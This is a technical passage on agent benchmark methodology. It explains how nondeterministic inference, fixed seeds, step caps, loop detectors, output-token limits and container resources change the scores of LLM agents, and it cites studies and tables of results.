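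Servers also split long prompts into chunks of varying size and cache earlier computations, which they may reuse or, when memory runs short, discard. This matters for agents because the scaffold typically resends the whole conversation at every step. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared logits computed from scratch with those computed from cached text. With vLLM's default settings and Llama 3.1 8B, only 3 of 14 pairs were identical to the last bit.

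Most of these changes have no visible effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) tracked the ten most probable tokens at each position over 50 runs with four mid-sized models. About 90% of the probabilities changed by less than 0.01%, and the larger changes were to probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. Greedy decoding is even less sensitive, because a token that drops from 0.80 to 0.77 is still the most probable. The choice changes only when the top two tokens are almost tied, but this happens many times in a long episode.

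### What a seed can and cannot fix

Evaluators often fix a random seed as well, but this has no effect under greedy decoding, which doesn't use the random numbers that a seed determines. Even when several tokens tie for the highest logit, SGLang's sampler returns the first of them in its list, as Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain in *LLM-42* (2026).

Above temperature 0 a seed has an effect, but it fixes only the random numbers, and the probabilities can still shift. In the earlier example, "Sydney" had a probability of 0.665 at temperature 1. If the software picks "Sydney" for any random number below its probability, a seed that produces 0.667 gives "opera". If a different batch size raises the probability to 0.668, the same seed gives "Sydney".

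### Making the model repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the model gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

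The researchers then replaced some of the *kernels*, the small programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on the GPU. The new kernels are *batch-invariant*, meaning that a request gets the same result to the last bit however many others share its batch. They add numbers in the same order at every batch size, even where another order would be faster. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

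Deterministic inference is slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with an improved attention kernel took 42.

SGLang's developers built a deterministic mode on these kernels the same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports tests of 50 trials each with Qwen3-8B. Normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a test, while deterministic mode produced only one in every test. Deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with the two faster attention backends, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

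The slowdown can be larger on a shared server, because one request that needs determinism forces the whole batch onto the slower kernels. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests in SGLang, and 415 when one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens normally, recomputes them in fixed-size blocks, and discards any that don't match. It reached 911 tokens per second in the same test. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a repeatable shape, which lets it keep most of the fast kernels.

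In late 2026, the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang are still off by default, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its version as beta. The modes also work better for some models than for others. Qin and colleagues tested both programs' modes, each with two attention backends, and compared logits 784 times per model and setup. On Llama 3.1 8B, the logits matched every time in three of the four setups. In the fourth, SGLang with the Triton backend, logits from generating text matched logits from feeding the same text back as a prompt in only 3 of 384 cases. An agent's server may have to reprocess text this way if it has lost its cache, because each response becomes part of the next prompt.

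On Gemma 3 4B, all four setups had mismatches in every kind of test. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3 4B. A mismatch in the logits usually leaves the chosen token unchanged, so comparing logits is a stricter test than comparing texts. Evaluators should still test repeated requests on their own model, under varying load, before relying on a deterministic mode. Qin and colleagues' own program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it runs on a single GPU, and its guarantee covers only a fixed hardware and software configuration.

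Hosted services offer weaker guarantees. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for its Ruby library, says that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0.0. OpenAI has offered a seed together with a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the server configuration. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says that outputs will mostly be identical if both match, but Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even then. A user of OpenAI's forum reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the company has deprecated the seed in its older interface and left it out of the newer one. Cohere's *Predictable outputs* says more definitely that the same seed gives the same tokens, though a model update may invalidate it.

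Any hosted model can change between runs, because the provider can update the model or its kernels without notice. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) reduced this risk by running the methods it compared on the same day and using a fixed model version where the provider offered one. This makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't make individual runs repeatable.

DeepSeek's reasoning model also ignores the temperature setting, so its outputs vary through ordinary sampling even at a nominal 0. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), two identical requests to DeepSeek R1 at "temperature 0" produced the same correct answer, but the amounts of reasoning differed by about 13%.

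### One different token in an agent episode

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of episodes on the same task and recorded the first token at which they differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B in the same scaffold, the median was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Temperature 0 delayed the split by only a few dozen tokens in trajectories that run to many thousands.

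If the chance of diverging were the same at every token, a median of 56 tokens would correspond to about 1.2% per token, and the chance of two episodes agreeing for 1,000 tokens would be roughly four in a million. This is only a rough guide because the real chance varies a lot between tokens, and chat responses can stay identical for longer. Gond and colleagues generated 512-token responses with Llama 3.1 8B, first with each request alone and then under load. Many pairs agreed for hundreds of tokens and some for all 512, but after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately.

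In an agent episode, a difference in wording can lead to different actions. The SWE-bench task django-9296 requires a small addition to Paginator, a Django class that splits lists into pages. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on it at temperature 0, and two episodes were identical for the first 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued its reasoning with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent then searched a single file whose location it had assumed. It was the right file, but the agent put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax. The second agent searched a whole directory and went on to solve the task.

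The researchers describe this as a small difference cascading into opposite outcomes, which is reasonable, but two episodes can't establish that token 94 decided the result. The agent made many more choices afterwards in both episodes, and either could have ended differently. A better test would be to restart the agent many times from each wording and compare the success rates.

Cascades like this may explain why greedy decoding did not make the agents' scores steadier. Once two trajectories have separated, it hardly matters whether a random draw or a rounding difference separated them. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they ran reasoning strategies 30 times at each of several temperatures. The interquartile range of the scores was about as wide at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases wider. They conclude that token sampling is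 not the dominant source of instability. But sampling could still separate the runs at 0.7, while rounding differences separate them at 0.

### A repeatable score is not a more precise one

If every run produces identical trajectories, the score is repeatable, but it still comes from one selection of tasks and one decoding rule. Greedy decoding can also bias the score, as it did for DeepSWE-preview.

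Exact replay does not require greedy decoding, however. With batch-invariant kernels and a fixed seed, both vLLM and SGLang can repeat a run at the developer's recommended temperature. This avoids the bias, but the run still contains only one random attempt at each task, and replaying it repeats the same outcomes. In the earlier example of 100 tasks with evenly spread difficulties, the standard error of benchmark accuracy is 4.1 points after one run and still 4.1 after ten replays.

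Evaluators who want both repeatability and precision can give each run its own seed. According to SGLang's *Deterministic inference*, the default seed in deterministic mode is 42. Anyone who forgets to change it could produce ten identical runs, treat them as independent, and conclude that the agent has no within-task variance.

Even with deterministic inference, the agent's environment can vary between runs. If a test command prints "4 passed in 0.42s" in one episode and "0.43s" in the next, the model receives a different prompt, and the trajectories can diverge. Search results, network delays and the machine resources given to the environment can vary too. Some benchmarks use a second language model to play a customer, and that model would need deterministic inference too. An evaluator can record the tool results and play them back, but this works only while the agent makes the same calls.

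### When exact replay is worth its cost

Replay is most useful when any difference would be informative. If a programmer reorganizes the scaffold's code without meaning to change its behavior, every trajectory should stay the same, and the first token that differs points to a bug. Replay also lets an outside auditor confirm that a published result came from the stated model and settings.

Exact replay helps less when the prompt is deliberately changed. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, altering the prompts at temperature 0 raised the share of distinct outputs from 24% to 57% for GPT-4o mini and from 9% to 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. With exact replay, a team that tests its agent every night can attribute a new failure to its edit. But even a harmless edit might cause a failure by sending the agent down a different path, so the team needs repeated runs to find out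 whether the edit lowered the success rate.

Estimating a score doesn't seem to require bit-level reproducibility, although Gond and colleagues list evaluation among the jobs that need it. At LMSYS's average slowdown of 34%, three deterministic runs take about as long as four ordinary ones, and the fourth run would reduce the standard error of benchmark accuracy by about 13%. The slowdown is worth accepting if someone will replay the runs, but otherwise the extra run is a better use of the time. Exact replay is rarely available with hosted models, and the best substitute is to save every full trajectory so that others can see what the agent did.

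## Capping the number of steps

A step cap limits how much an evaluation can cost, but it doesn't necessarily make scores steadier, and a tight cap can change which of two agents scores higher.

### Why the loop needs a limit

The scaffold keeps calling the model and running the tools it requests until the model gives a final answer or calls a "finish" tool, which may never happen.

Suppose an agent tries to open "budget.xlsx" when the file's real name is "budget_2024.xlsx". The tool returns an error, and the model tries the same name again. The conversation now contains the same failed call twice. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so a third attempt becomes more likely, especially at a low temperature.

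Stuck episodes are expensive because the scaffold resends the conversation at every step. If each step adds $k$ tokens, an episode of $T$ steps makes the model read

$$k + 2k + \dots + Tk = \frac{kT(T+1)}{2}$$

tokens, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. If 95 of 100 episodes finish in 10 steps and the other five run for 200, those five account for 95% of all the tokens read. With a cap of 30, they would account for 31% of a much smaller total. Providers usually charge less for text they have cached, which lowers the bill but doesn't remove the problem.

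### What counts as a step

Some benchmarks count each model response as one step, while others count tool calls, so a model that requests three searches in a single response uses three steps. Others count iterations of the scaffold's loop, which may include responses with no valid action.

*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 steps for everyday office tasks in seven languages. The agent can use only one application at a time, and switching to another takes a step. In one French task, an agent checks an expense claim, updates a spreadsheet and emails the treasurer in seven steps: two to read files, one to edit a cell, one to send the email, two to switch applications and one to finish. The paper's measure of task length excludes switching and finishing, so it would count four steps. In a scaffold that offered all the tools at once, the same work would take five.

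Papers also use the word "turn" in different ways. In *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a turn is one of a series of questions about scientific papers, and the agent may take up to 10 steps on each question. In *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a turn is one complete plan for a household task, which the agent revises after learning which hidden constraints the plan broke.

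Step limits can differ even within one comparison. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well agents use what they have saved from earlier sessions, ran four scaffolds with the same model but kept each scaffold's own stopping rule. Hermes stops after 50 iterations, nanobot after 30 and ZeroClaw at a "recursion limit" of 100, while Agent-Zero has only a time limit. ZeroClaw's limit may be about the same as Hermes's, because ZeroClaw runs on LangGraph, which counts passes through the nodes of a graph. In a simple agent loop, the model is one node and the tools are another, so a limit of 100 would allow about 50 model responses.

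The benchmark also sets an outer limit of 25 turns, but this doesn't equalize the scaffolds, because each runs its entire loop inside one benchmark step. This doesn't affect Xue and colleagues' main comparison, which is between each scaffold with and without its saved experience, under the same limits. But differences between the scaffolds' absolute scores could partly reflect their different limits.

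### Success as a function of the cap

Let $N$ be the number of steps an agent takes to complete a task successfully in a given episode, with $N$ infinite if it would never succeed. Success under a cap of $T$ steps is

$$F(T) = \Pr(N \le T),$$

averaged over the tasks. The curve rises with $T$ and levels off at the share of tasks the agent would solve with unlimited steps. A benchmark score with a cap of 30 estimates one point on this curve, $F(30)$.

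Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks by step 20 and no more after that, while agent B solves 40% by step 20 and 60% by step 60. A leads by 10 points with a cap of 20 steps, but B leads by 10 with a cap of 60. If B's later successes come at a steady rate, the two agents tie at a cap of 40. More runs would make the estimate of each gap more precise, but which agent is better would still depend on the cap.

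A step cap can reverse the ranking of two systems, as a limit on memory calls alone did in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (Shao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested Qwen3-8B with two memory systems on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long histories of earlier conversations. The model searched HippoRAG only once per question but often searched LiCoMemory repeatedly. With 400 irrelevant sessions added to the history, HippoRAG led by 58.2% to 52.2% when only answers found within two memory calls counted as correct. With a limit of five calls, LiCoMemory led by 63.1% to 58.2%.

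The step cap can also affect whether a trained model beats its untrained version. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises whole episodes and receives a reward for success. The trained models did clearly better when allowed many turns, but their lead shrank when turns were few, and on some tasks the untrained models then did better.

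To find out why, the researchers put trained and untrained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained version did better in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a grid game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the comparison, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Training had mainly improved recovery from errors, which takes extra steps that a tight cap doesn't allow.

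Zhu and colleagues count a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds within $T$ turns. For a single task, the probability of this is $1-(1-F(T))^8$ rather than $F(T)$, so a task that the agent solves 20% of the time within $T$ turns has an 83% chance of counting as solved. In an ordinary benchmark with one attempt per task, their curves might therefore cross at a different cap, or not at all.

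### Predictable costs, noisy scores

A step cap lets an evaluator calculate the maximum cost of a run before starting it. The cap's effect on the variance of the score depends on where it is set.

If an agent always solves a task in 15 to 25 steps, it succeeds every time with a cap of 30 and fails every time with a cap of 10, so the within-task variance is zero under either cap. With a cap of 20, it succeeds about half the time, and the variance is about 0.25, its maximum. If 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are like this and the other 80 each have the same outcome on every run, the standard error of benchmark accuracy is about 2.2 points with a cap of 20 and zero with a cap of 30.

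The slope of the curve near the cap indicates how serious the problem is. $F(T+1)-F(T)$ is the share of episodes in which the agent needed exactly one more step to succeed. Where the curve is steep, a mistyped command, a network error or a small difference in how the benchmark counts steps can turn a success into a failure. On the plateau, they hardly affect the score.

Benchmarks also differ in what happens when an agent reaches the cap. Dong and colleagues give it one extra response to sum up its findings and answer. In WorldBench, the scoring program checks the files as the agent left them, so an agent that has done the work but not called "finish" can still pass. Other benchmarks count every unfinished episode as a failure. The same agent with the same cap could get three different scores under these rules.

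### What happens when researchers vary the cap

Ranaldi and colleagues ran six of their nine models at five step caps. The scores in the table are the percentage of tasks the agent completed without changing any unrelated file. The last column gives the share of episodes that reached the benchmark's usual cap of 30 steps.

| Model | Cap 10 | Cap 20 | Cap 30 | Cap 40 | Cap 50 | Reached cap of 30 |
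|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 38.4 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 49.5 | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 27.3 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 17% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 21.6 | 31.5 | 34.6 | 35.8 | 36.0 | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2 | 21.0 | 24.1 | 25.6 | 26.0 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 13.7 | 52% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 5.2 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 58% |

Raising the cap from 10 to 30 steps added between 5.6 and 13.0 points, and raising it from 30 to 50 added between 0.3 and 1.9. The second gain is surprisingly small given how often the weaker models reached the cap. EuroLLM-9B ran out of steps in 58% of its episodes, yet 20 more steps added only 1.1 points. The researchers found that agents mostly spent the extra steps rereading files and making unproductive edits, so a cap can stop many episodes without greatly reducing the number that succeed.

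The six models in the sweep ranked in the same order at every cap. This is only limited evidence that rankings don't depend on the cap, because most of these models had scores that were far apart to begin with. GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B, which were not in the sweep, scored 48.8 and 48.0 at the usual cap, close to Gemini-3.1-Pro's 49.2. They reached the cap in 17% and 19% of episodes, more often than Gemini-3.1-Pro did, so they may have had more to gain from a higher one. If GPT-5 had gained half a point more than Gemini-3.1-Pro, it would have ranked first.

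The step cap may change the size of the differences between models even when their ranking stays the same. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 7.4 times as high as EuroLLM-9B with a cap of 10 steps and 4.2 times as high with a cap of 50.

Dong and colleagues found a similar curve with a much earlier plateau. In EpiBench, when they increased the limit from 5 to 10 tool calls, success rose and the share of failures caused by the limit fell sharply. Success hardly changed from 10 to 15. But this limit applies to each question, and most episodes have four to six questions, so a cap of 10 in EpiBench is a very different restriction from a cap of 10 per task in WorldBench.

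Longer tasks need a higher step cap. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying et al., 2026) tested agents on 406 professional assignments and scored the recorded runs at limits from 8 to 48 turns. GPT-6 Astra met an average of 40% of the weighted requirements within 16 turns and Claude Opus 5.5 within 18, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed 24 turns and Kimi-K2.5 42. With a cap of 20 turns, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have scored below 40%, although it finished at 61.9%.

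The scaffold also made a large difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash finished at 61.9% in the researchers' own scaffold, 48.6% in Pi and 40.7% in OpenCode. Each scaffold has its own prompts and tools, and a turn may accomplish more in one than in another, so a cap that suits one scaffold may not suit the others.

In AdaPlanBench, the cap had almost no effect. Liu and colleagues allowed 20 turns, but episodes averaged between 4.5 and 6.4 turns, depending on the model. Only GPT-5 reached the cap, in one of its 307 tasks.

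Changing the cap can also change how agents fail while leaving the score almost the same. Shao and colleagues first ran LiCoMemory with a low step cap, then reran all 7,800 episodes in which the agent had made exactly two memory calls, this time with a cap of six steps. Qwen3-8B's accuracy across the full set of 10,000 episodes rose only from 61.5% to 63.2%. But wrong answers given within two calls fell from 38.5% to 9.6% of episodes, and episodes with more than two calls rose from none to 37.7%. A developer might conclude from the first set of records that the agent stops searching too soon, and from the second that it searches too much.

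### Choosing a cap

The best starting point is a pilot with a generous cap. The evaluator runs every agent on a sample of tasks, records the step at which each successful episode ends, and plots the cumulative share of successes against the number of steps. Every agent should get the same cap, set where all the curves have flattened. The slowest agent then determines the cap, but this adds few steps to the other agents' runs because they usually finish earlier.

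A small pilot can miss late successes. If none of $n$ independent episodes succeeds after step 30, the true share of episodes that succeed that late could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. This upper bound is 6% for 50 episodes, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. The evaluator should also set the rule for choosing the cap before looking at the curves. In the example of agents A and B, anyone who saw the curves first could choose a cap that made either agent win.

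Recording how often each agent reaches the cap during the main evaluation is useful. If every stopped episode counts as a failure, this share is the most that a higher cap could add to the score, because raising the cap would not change episodes that ended earlier. An agent that reaches the cap in 2% of episodes could gain at most 2 percentage points. When the share is large, only a test with a higher cap can show how much the limit lowers the score, as EuroLLM-9B's results illustrate.

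Some scaffolds can save a stopped episode and resume it later. Continuing the stopped episodes is then the way to test a higher cap with the least compute. Otherwise, the evaluator should rerun all the tasks, not just the ones that ran out of steps. If 20 episodes reached the cap and each of those tasks had a 30% chance of success on a new attempt under the same cap, rerunning only those 20 would add about six successes without any change to the cap. Shao and colleagues reduced this problem by selecting episodes by number of memory calls, so their reruns included correct answers as well as wrong ones.

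### Cutting long runs afterwards

Separate runs at each cap are often unnecessary. If the cap doesn't change how the model or the scaffold behaves, the first 20 steps of an episode with a cap of 60 are just like an episode with a cap of 20. To estimate $F(20)$, the evaluator can run every task once with the highest cap and count any success after step 20 as a failure. Testing WorldBench's five caps separately takes up to 150 steps per task, while one run with a cap of 50 would cover them all.

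A curve from a single set of episodes is also less noisy. Gemini-3.1-Pro's score fell from 49.6 to 49.5 when the cap rose from 40 to 50. This could be chance variation between separate runs, or the agent could have damaged a file in the extra steps. With a single set of long runs, we could tell from the records which had happened.

The records must contain whatever the benchmark would have scored at the lower cap. For WorldBench, they must include a copy of the files after every step, since an agent may have completed its edits without yet calling "finish". For EpiBench, the evaluator would have to go back to the tenth step and ask the model for its extra answer, because a longer episode's record doesn't include one.

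Cutting finished episodes short to score them under a smaller budget fails if the prompt tells agents their budget. A model with "two steps left" in its prompt may stop searching and answer with what it has, while the same model with 50 steps left would continue. Its long episode therefore doesn't show what it would have answered with a smaller budget. Shao and colleagues did not tell agents about the call budgets they applied to the finished episodes, because changing the prompt for each budget would have changed the agents' behavior as well as the scoring rule.

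Their rerun of LiCoMemory suggests how large the error can be. Qwen3-8B answered correctly within two memory calls in 61.5% of episodes under the original low step limit, but in only 52.8% when rerun with six steps. Cutting the longer episodes at two calls would therefore have underestimated the score under the original limit by 8.7 points. Presumably the low limit led the agent to answer sooner, and many of those early answers were right. The gap was 1.8 points for Qwen3-32B and almost zero for Qwen3-235B, so the error depends heavily on the agent.

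### Loop detectors

A plain cap lets a stuck agent use up all its remaining steps. A loop detector is meant to end such episodes sooner by checking for repetition, which saves money without taking steps away from agents that are still making progress.

The detector in WorldBench ends an episode when the agent performs the same action five times in a row. It ended only 1% to 8% of episodes, depending on the model, while the step cap ended 10% to 58%. Many agents that reached the cap were repeating themselves in ways this rule doesn't cover. An agent can alternate between two files, which Qiu and colleagues counted as a loop, or keep rewording a hopeless search.

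A broader rule ends more loops but is more likely to stop an agent that would have succeeded. AdaPlanBench ends an episode after two consecutive turns in which the plan is still invalid but breaks no new constraint. Liu and colleagues reason that such an agent must be repeating mistakes it already knows about. The rule ended 17.9% of episodes on average, from about 9% for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 32% for GPT-5-Nano. It affected the results far more than the 20-turn cap did.

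Some of those agents may have been making progress. Suppose a plan breaks two constraints that the agent already knows about, and on the next turn the agent fixes only one. Neither plan has broken a new constraint, so the episode ends when the agent is one correction away from a valid plan. Liu and colleagues expect a rule that stopped episodes later would mostly make them longer without adding many successes, but they did not test one. If a tenth of GPT-5-Nano's stopped episodes would have led to valid plans, its rate of valid plans would rise by about 3 percentage points.

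Strict rules can produce false positives too. An agent waiting for a long computation may reasonably run the same status command many times. Comparing the tool results as well as the actions helps if the status changes, but not if the command prints "still running" every time.

In the pilot, evaluators can let the detector flag episodes without stopping them, then measure the share of flagged episodes that later succeed. Stopping at the flag would have turned these successes into failures. If the share is close to zero for every agent, the detector is safe to use alongside a high cap. If it is much higher for one agent than for the others, the detector would bias the comparison against that agent.

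### Safety limits and budgets

The right cap also depends on its purpose. A safety limit is there only to end episodes that have gone wrong, so it should be high enough that agents rarely reach it, and the prompt doesn't need to mention it. AdaPlanBench's 20-turn cap is a limit of this kind.

Staying within a step budget is part of the skill being tested when, for example, a company pays for every search or a customer is waiting for an answer. In such cases, an agent that needs 60 steps is worse at the job than one that needs 10. The evaluator should then tell the agents their budget and report it with the score. Shao and colleagues report the budget by calling their measure "Pass@2", meaning a correct answer within two memory calls. But the agents didn't know about the budget, so the measure shows only whether they happened to stay within it, not how well they could work under it.

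Scores are hardest to interpret when agents often reach the cap but don't know about it. A programming agent that tests its code before finishing may run out of steps, while a careless agent finishes in time. The careless agent gets the higher score, but a user who imposes no cap might well prefer the careful one.

Agents can also learn to work within budgets. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of allowed turns during training, which improved performance at both tight and generous limits. A low score under a tight cap may therefore mean that the agent trained only on long episodes, not that it lacks the knowledge to do the task.

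## Limiting output length, time and computing resources

Besides capping steps, evaluators limit the tokens in each response, the time an episode may take, and the memory and processors available to the agent's tools. An agent can reach one of these limits well before its step cap. Limits that are too tight lower some agents' scores much more than others', and agents that reason at length are especially at risk.

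### How a short allowance becomes a zero

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and on many services the reasoning counts toward the *output cap*, the largest number of tokens a model may generate in one response. Suppose the cap is 300 tokens and the agent is working on the architects question. The model uses 285 tokens reasoning about which building to look up, then starts a tool call. The server stops it after `{"query": "architect of Syd`. The scaffold can't parse an incomplete tool call, so it can't run the search. If the model had reasoned for another 15 tokens, the response would contain no tool call at all. Some scaffolds end the episode there, and the scoring program gives it a 0. Others return an error and let the model try again, but it may well run out of tokens again.

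An evaluator may not be able to tell from the records why a response contains no tool calls. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) describes serving interfaces that lose tool calls and return a normal response with an empty list of calls, which looks like a model declining to act. A response that ran out of tokens before its first call can look the same, unless the evaluator also saves the *stop reason*, a field in which the server records why generation ended.

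Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of the cap in a simpler setting without tools. Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set with greedy decoding, and only the cap changed between runs.

| Output cap (tokens) | Responses that reached the cap | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
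| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

In a separate run with the model's thinking mode on and a cap of 256 tokens, every response reached the cap. On average the model spent all 256 tokens on reasoning and none on an answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. Verma warns against comparing this with a run without thinking at the same cap, because the two modes leave very different amounts of room for the answer. Evaluators can make this mistake without noticing because, as Verma describes in *What Broke & Why* (2026), they often copy the cap from a setup for models that don't reason, where it was large enough.

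### Limits on a response and limits on an episode

Giving every model the same output cap favors models that write short responses. Soni allowed 1,024 tokens for each of the 19 models on the leaderboard, including the reasoning models, and labeled a task "Tool-Skip" if the model produced no valid tool call when the task required one. A response that ran out of tokens before its call would get the same label. The Tool-Skip rate therefore measures a model's tendency to use tools only if few responses reached the cap.

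An output cap applies to each response, while a whole-episode token limit covers all the responses together and often counts the text the model reads as well. An agent that writes 300 tokens per step under an output cap of 1,024 can still exhaust such an episode limit after a few dozen steps, because the scaffold keeps resending the growing conversation and that text counts toward the limit, so raising the output cap would not help.

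The *context window*, the most text a model can process at once, is another limit, and the prompt and the response share it. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment that failed because of this limit. The researchers ran models locally in Ollama, whose default window is 4,096 tokens. After Ollama reserved space for the output, about 2,050 tokens remained for the prompt, but the median prompt was about 5,500 tokens long. The server cut the excess, including the tool definitions, without returning an error. All three models scored 1% or less, and 79% of Gemma-4's output was malformed. The malformed output disappeared once the researchers set the window correctly.

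### ToolBottleneckBench

*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of output caps for agents, began as a study of what makes tool use difficult. It uses 36 families of synthetic office tasks, such as deciding whether to escalate an overdue case. Within a family, the request, facts, correct decision and necessary tools stay the same, while one of four things changes: the size of the catalog from which a search program picks tools, the number of tool descriptions the model sees, the number of calls the task requires, or the format of the records the tools return.

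One study tested 21 configurations, each a model with its provider and settings, and graded 20,408 episodes with an exact program. The program also recorded which limit, if any, ended a failed episode. Every configuration was limited to 1,024 output tokens per response, 128,000 tokens per episode, including everything the model read, and two more tool calls than the task required. A response that reached the output cap ended the episode.

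Showing the model 128 tools instead of 8 lowered success by 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 9.9 to 14.6). The necessary tools were always among those shown, and the scaffold hid the others after the model's first call to one of them. When all 128 stayed visible, success fell by 17.5 points. Requiring more calls had no clear average effect, and changing the format of the records had only small effects.

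The output cap may explain some of what looks like difficulty choosing from a long menu of tools. Of the 3,024 episodes at each menu size, 48 ended at the cap with the small menu and 411 with the large one. In 391 of those 411, the model had not yet called any tool. In the nine configurations that reported their reasoning tokens, 171 first responses to the large menu reached the cap. Of these, 120 contained only reasoning, 39 stopped partway through a tool call, and 12 stopped in ordinary text. Most of the 120 came from one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

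The grader checked requirements in a fixed order, so when an episode reached the output cap before making a tool call, it labeled the failure as one of tool selection. All 849 failures with that label came from episodes with no tool calls, and 838 of those episodes had ended at the output cap.

Xu and colleagues calculated bounds on the menu effect because these counts don't show how many of the truncated episodes the agents would otherwise have solved. The 48 episodes are 1.6% of 3,024, and the 411 are 13.6%. The true effect would be $-12.3-1.6=-13.9$ points if the agents would have solved all of the 48 and none of the 411, and $-12.3+13.6=+1.3$ points in the opposite case. If the agents would have solved the same share of truncated episodes with both menus, the range narrows to between $-12.3$ and $-0.3$ points, so truncation could explain anywhere from none to nearly all of the penalty.

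To find out, the researchers ran some configurations again with larger caps. The table shows the results for the ones that truncated heavily.

| Experiment | Output cap | Episodes truncated with 128 tools | Effect of the larger menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two configurations | 1,024 | 29% to 36% | −23.6 points |
| | 4,096 | 20% to 25% | −21.3 points |
| Six configurations | 1,024 | 31% to 70% | −43.7 points |
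| | 16,384 | 0% to 1.4% | −2.7 points |

Most of the menu penalty disappeared at a cap of 16,384 tokens, but a test that stopped at 4,096 might have suggested that the cap hardly mattered. The remaining penalty was 2.7 points, with an interval of 0.9 to 4.7, which excludes zero. The six configurations were in this experiment because they truncated often, so the result doesn't carry over to all 21. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points with the larger menu but truncated only 0.7% of its episodes, so something other than truncation must have caused its loss.

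The tight cap also made results less repeatable. Across the eight configurations in the larger experiment, including two controls whose outputs were rarely or never truncated, repeated episodes disagreed on 17.5% of conditions at 1,024 tokens and on 8.1% at 16,384. Two independent attempts at a task with success probability $p$ disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the task's variance, so the average within-task variance fell from about 0.088 to 0.041 with the larger cap. An output cap can add random error as well as bias if a model's reasoning fits within it only some of the time.

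The limit on the whole episode had an even larger effect on long tasks. Agents succeeded in 91.2% of tasks that required 2 calls, 87.5% of those that required 6, 85.0% of those that required 14, and none of those that required 30. The median episode had used 132,392 tokens after 20 calls, so most agents ran out of tokens with a third of the work still to do. Their failure is therefore almost no evidence of whether they could have finished with a higher limit.

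### Memory and processors

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported an experiment measuring how much the computing resources given to coding agents affect their benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 had not matched the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the *containers*, the isolated environments in which the agents worked.

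Container software lets users set both the memory a container is guaranteed and the limit at which it is killed. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended value, so even a momentary spike in memory use could end an episode. The official leaderboard used a more lenient service. Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks at six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended values (1x) to no limit. The score was 6 points higher without limits than at 1x.

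As the resource limit rose from 1x to 3x, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in the score was within the noise (p = 0.40). Most of the agents whose containers had crashed were not on the way to a solution anyway. Above 3x, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from agents solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits ruled out.

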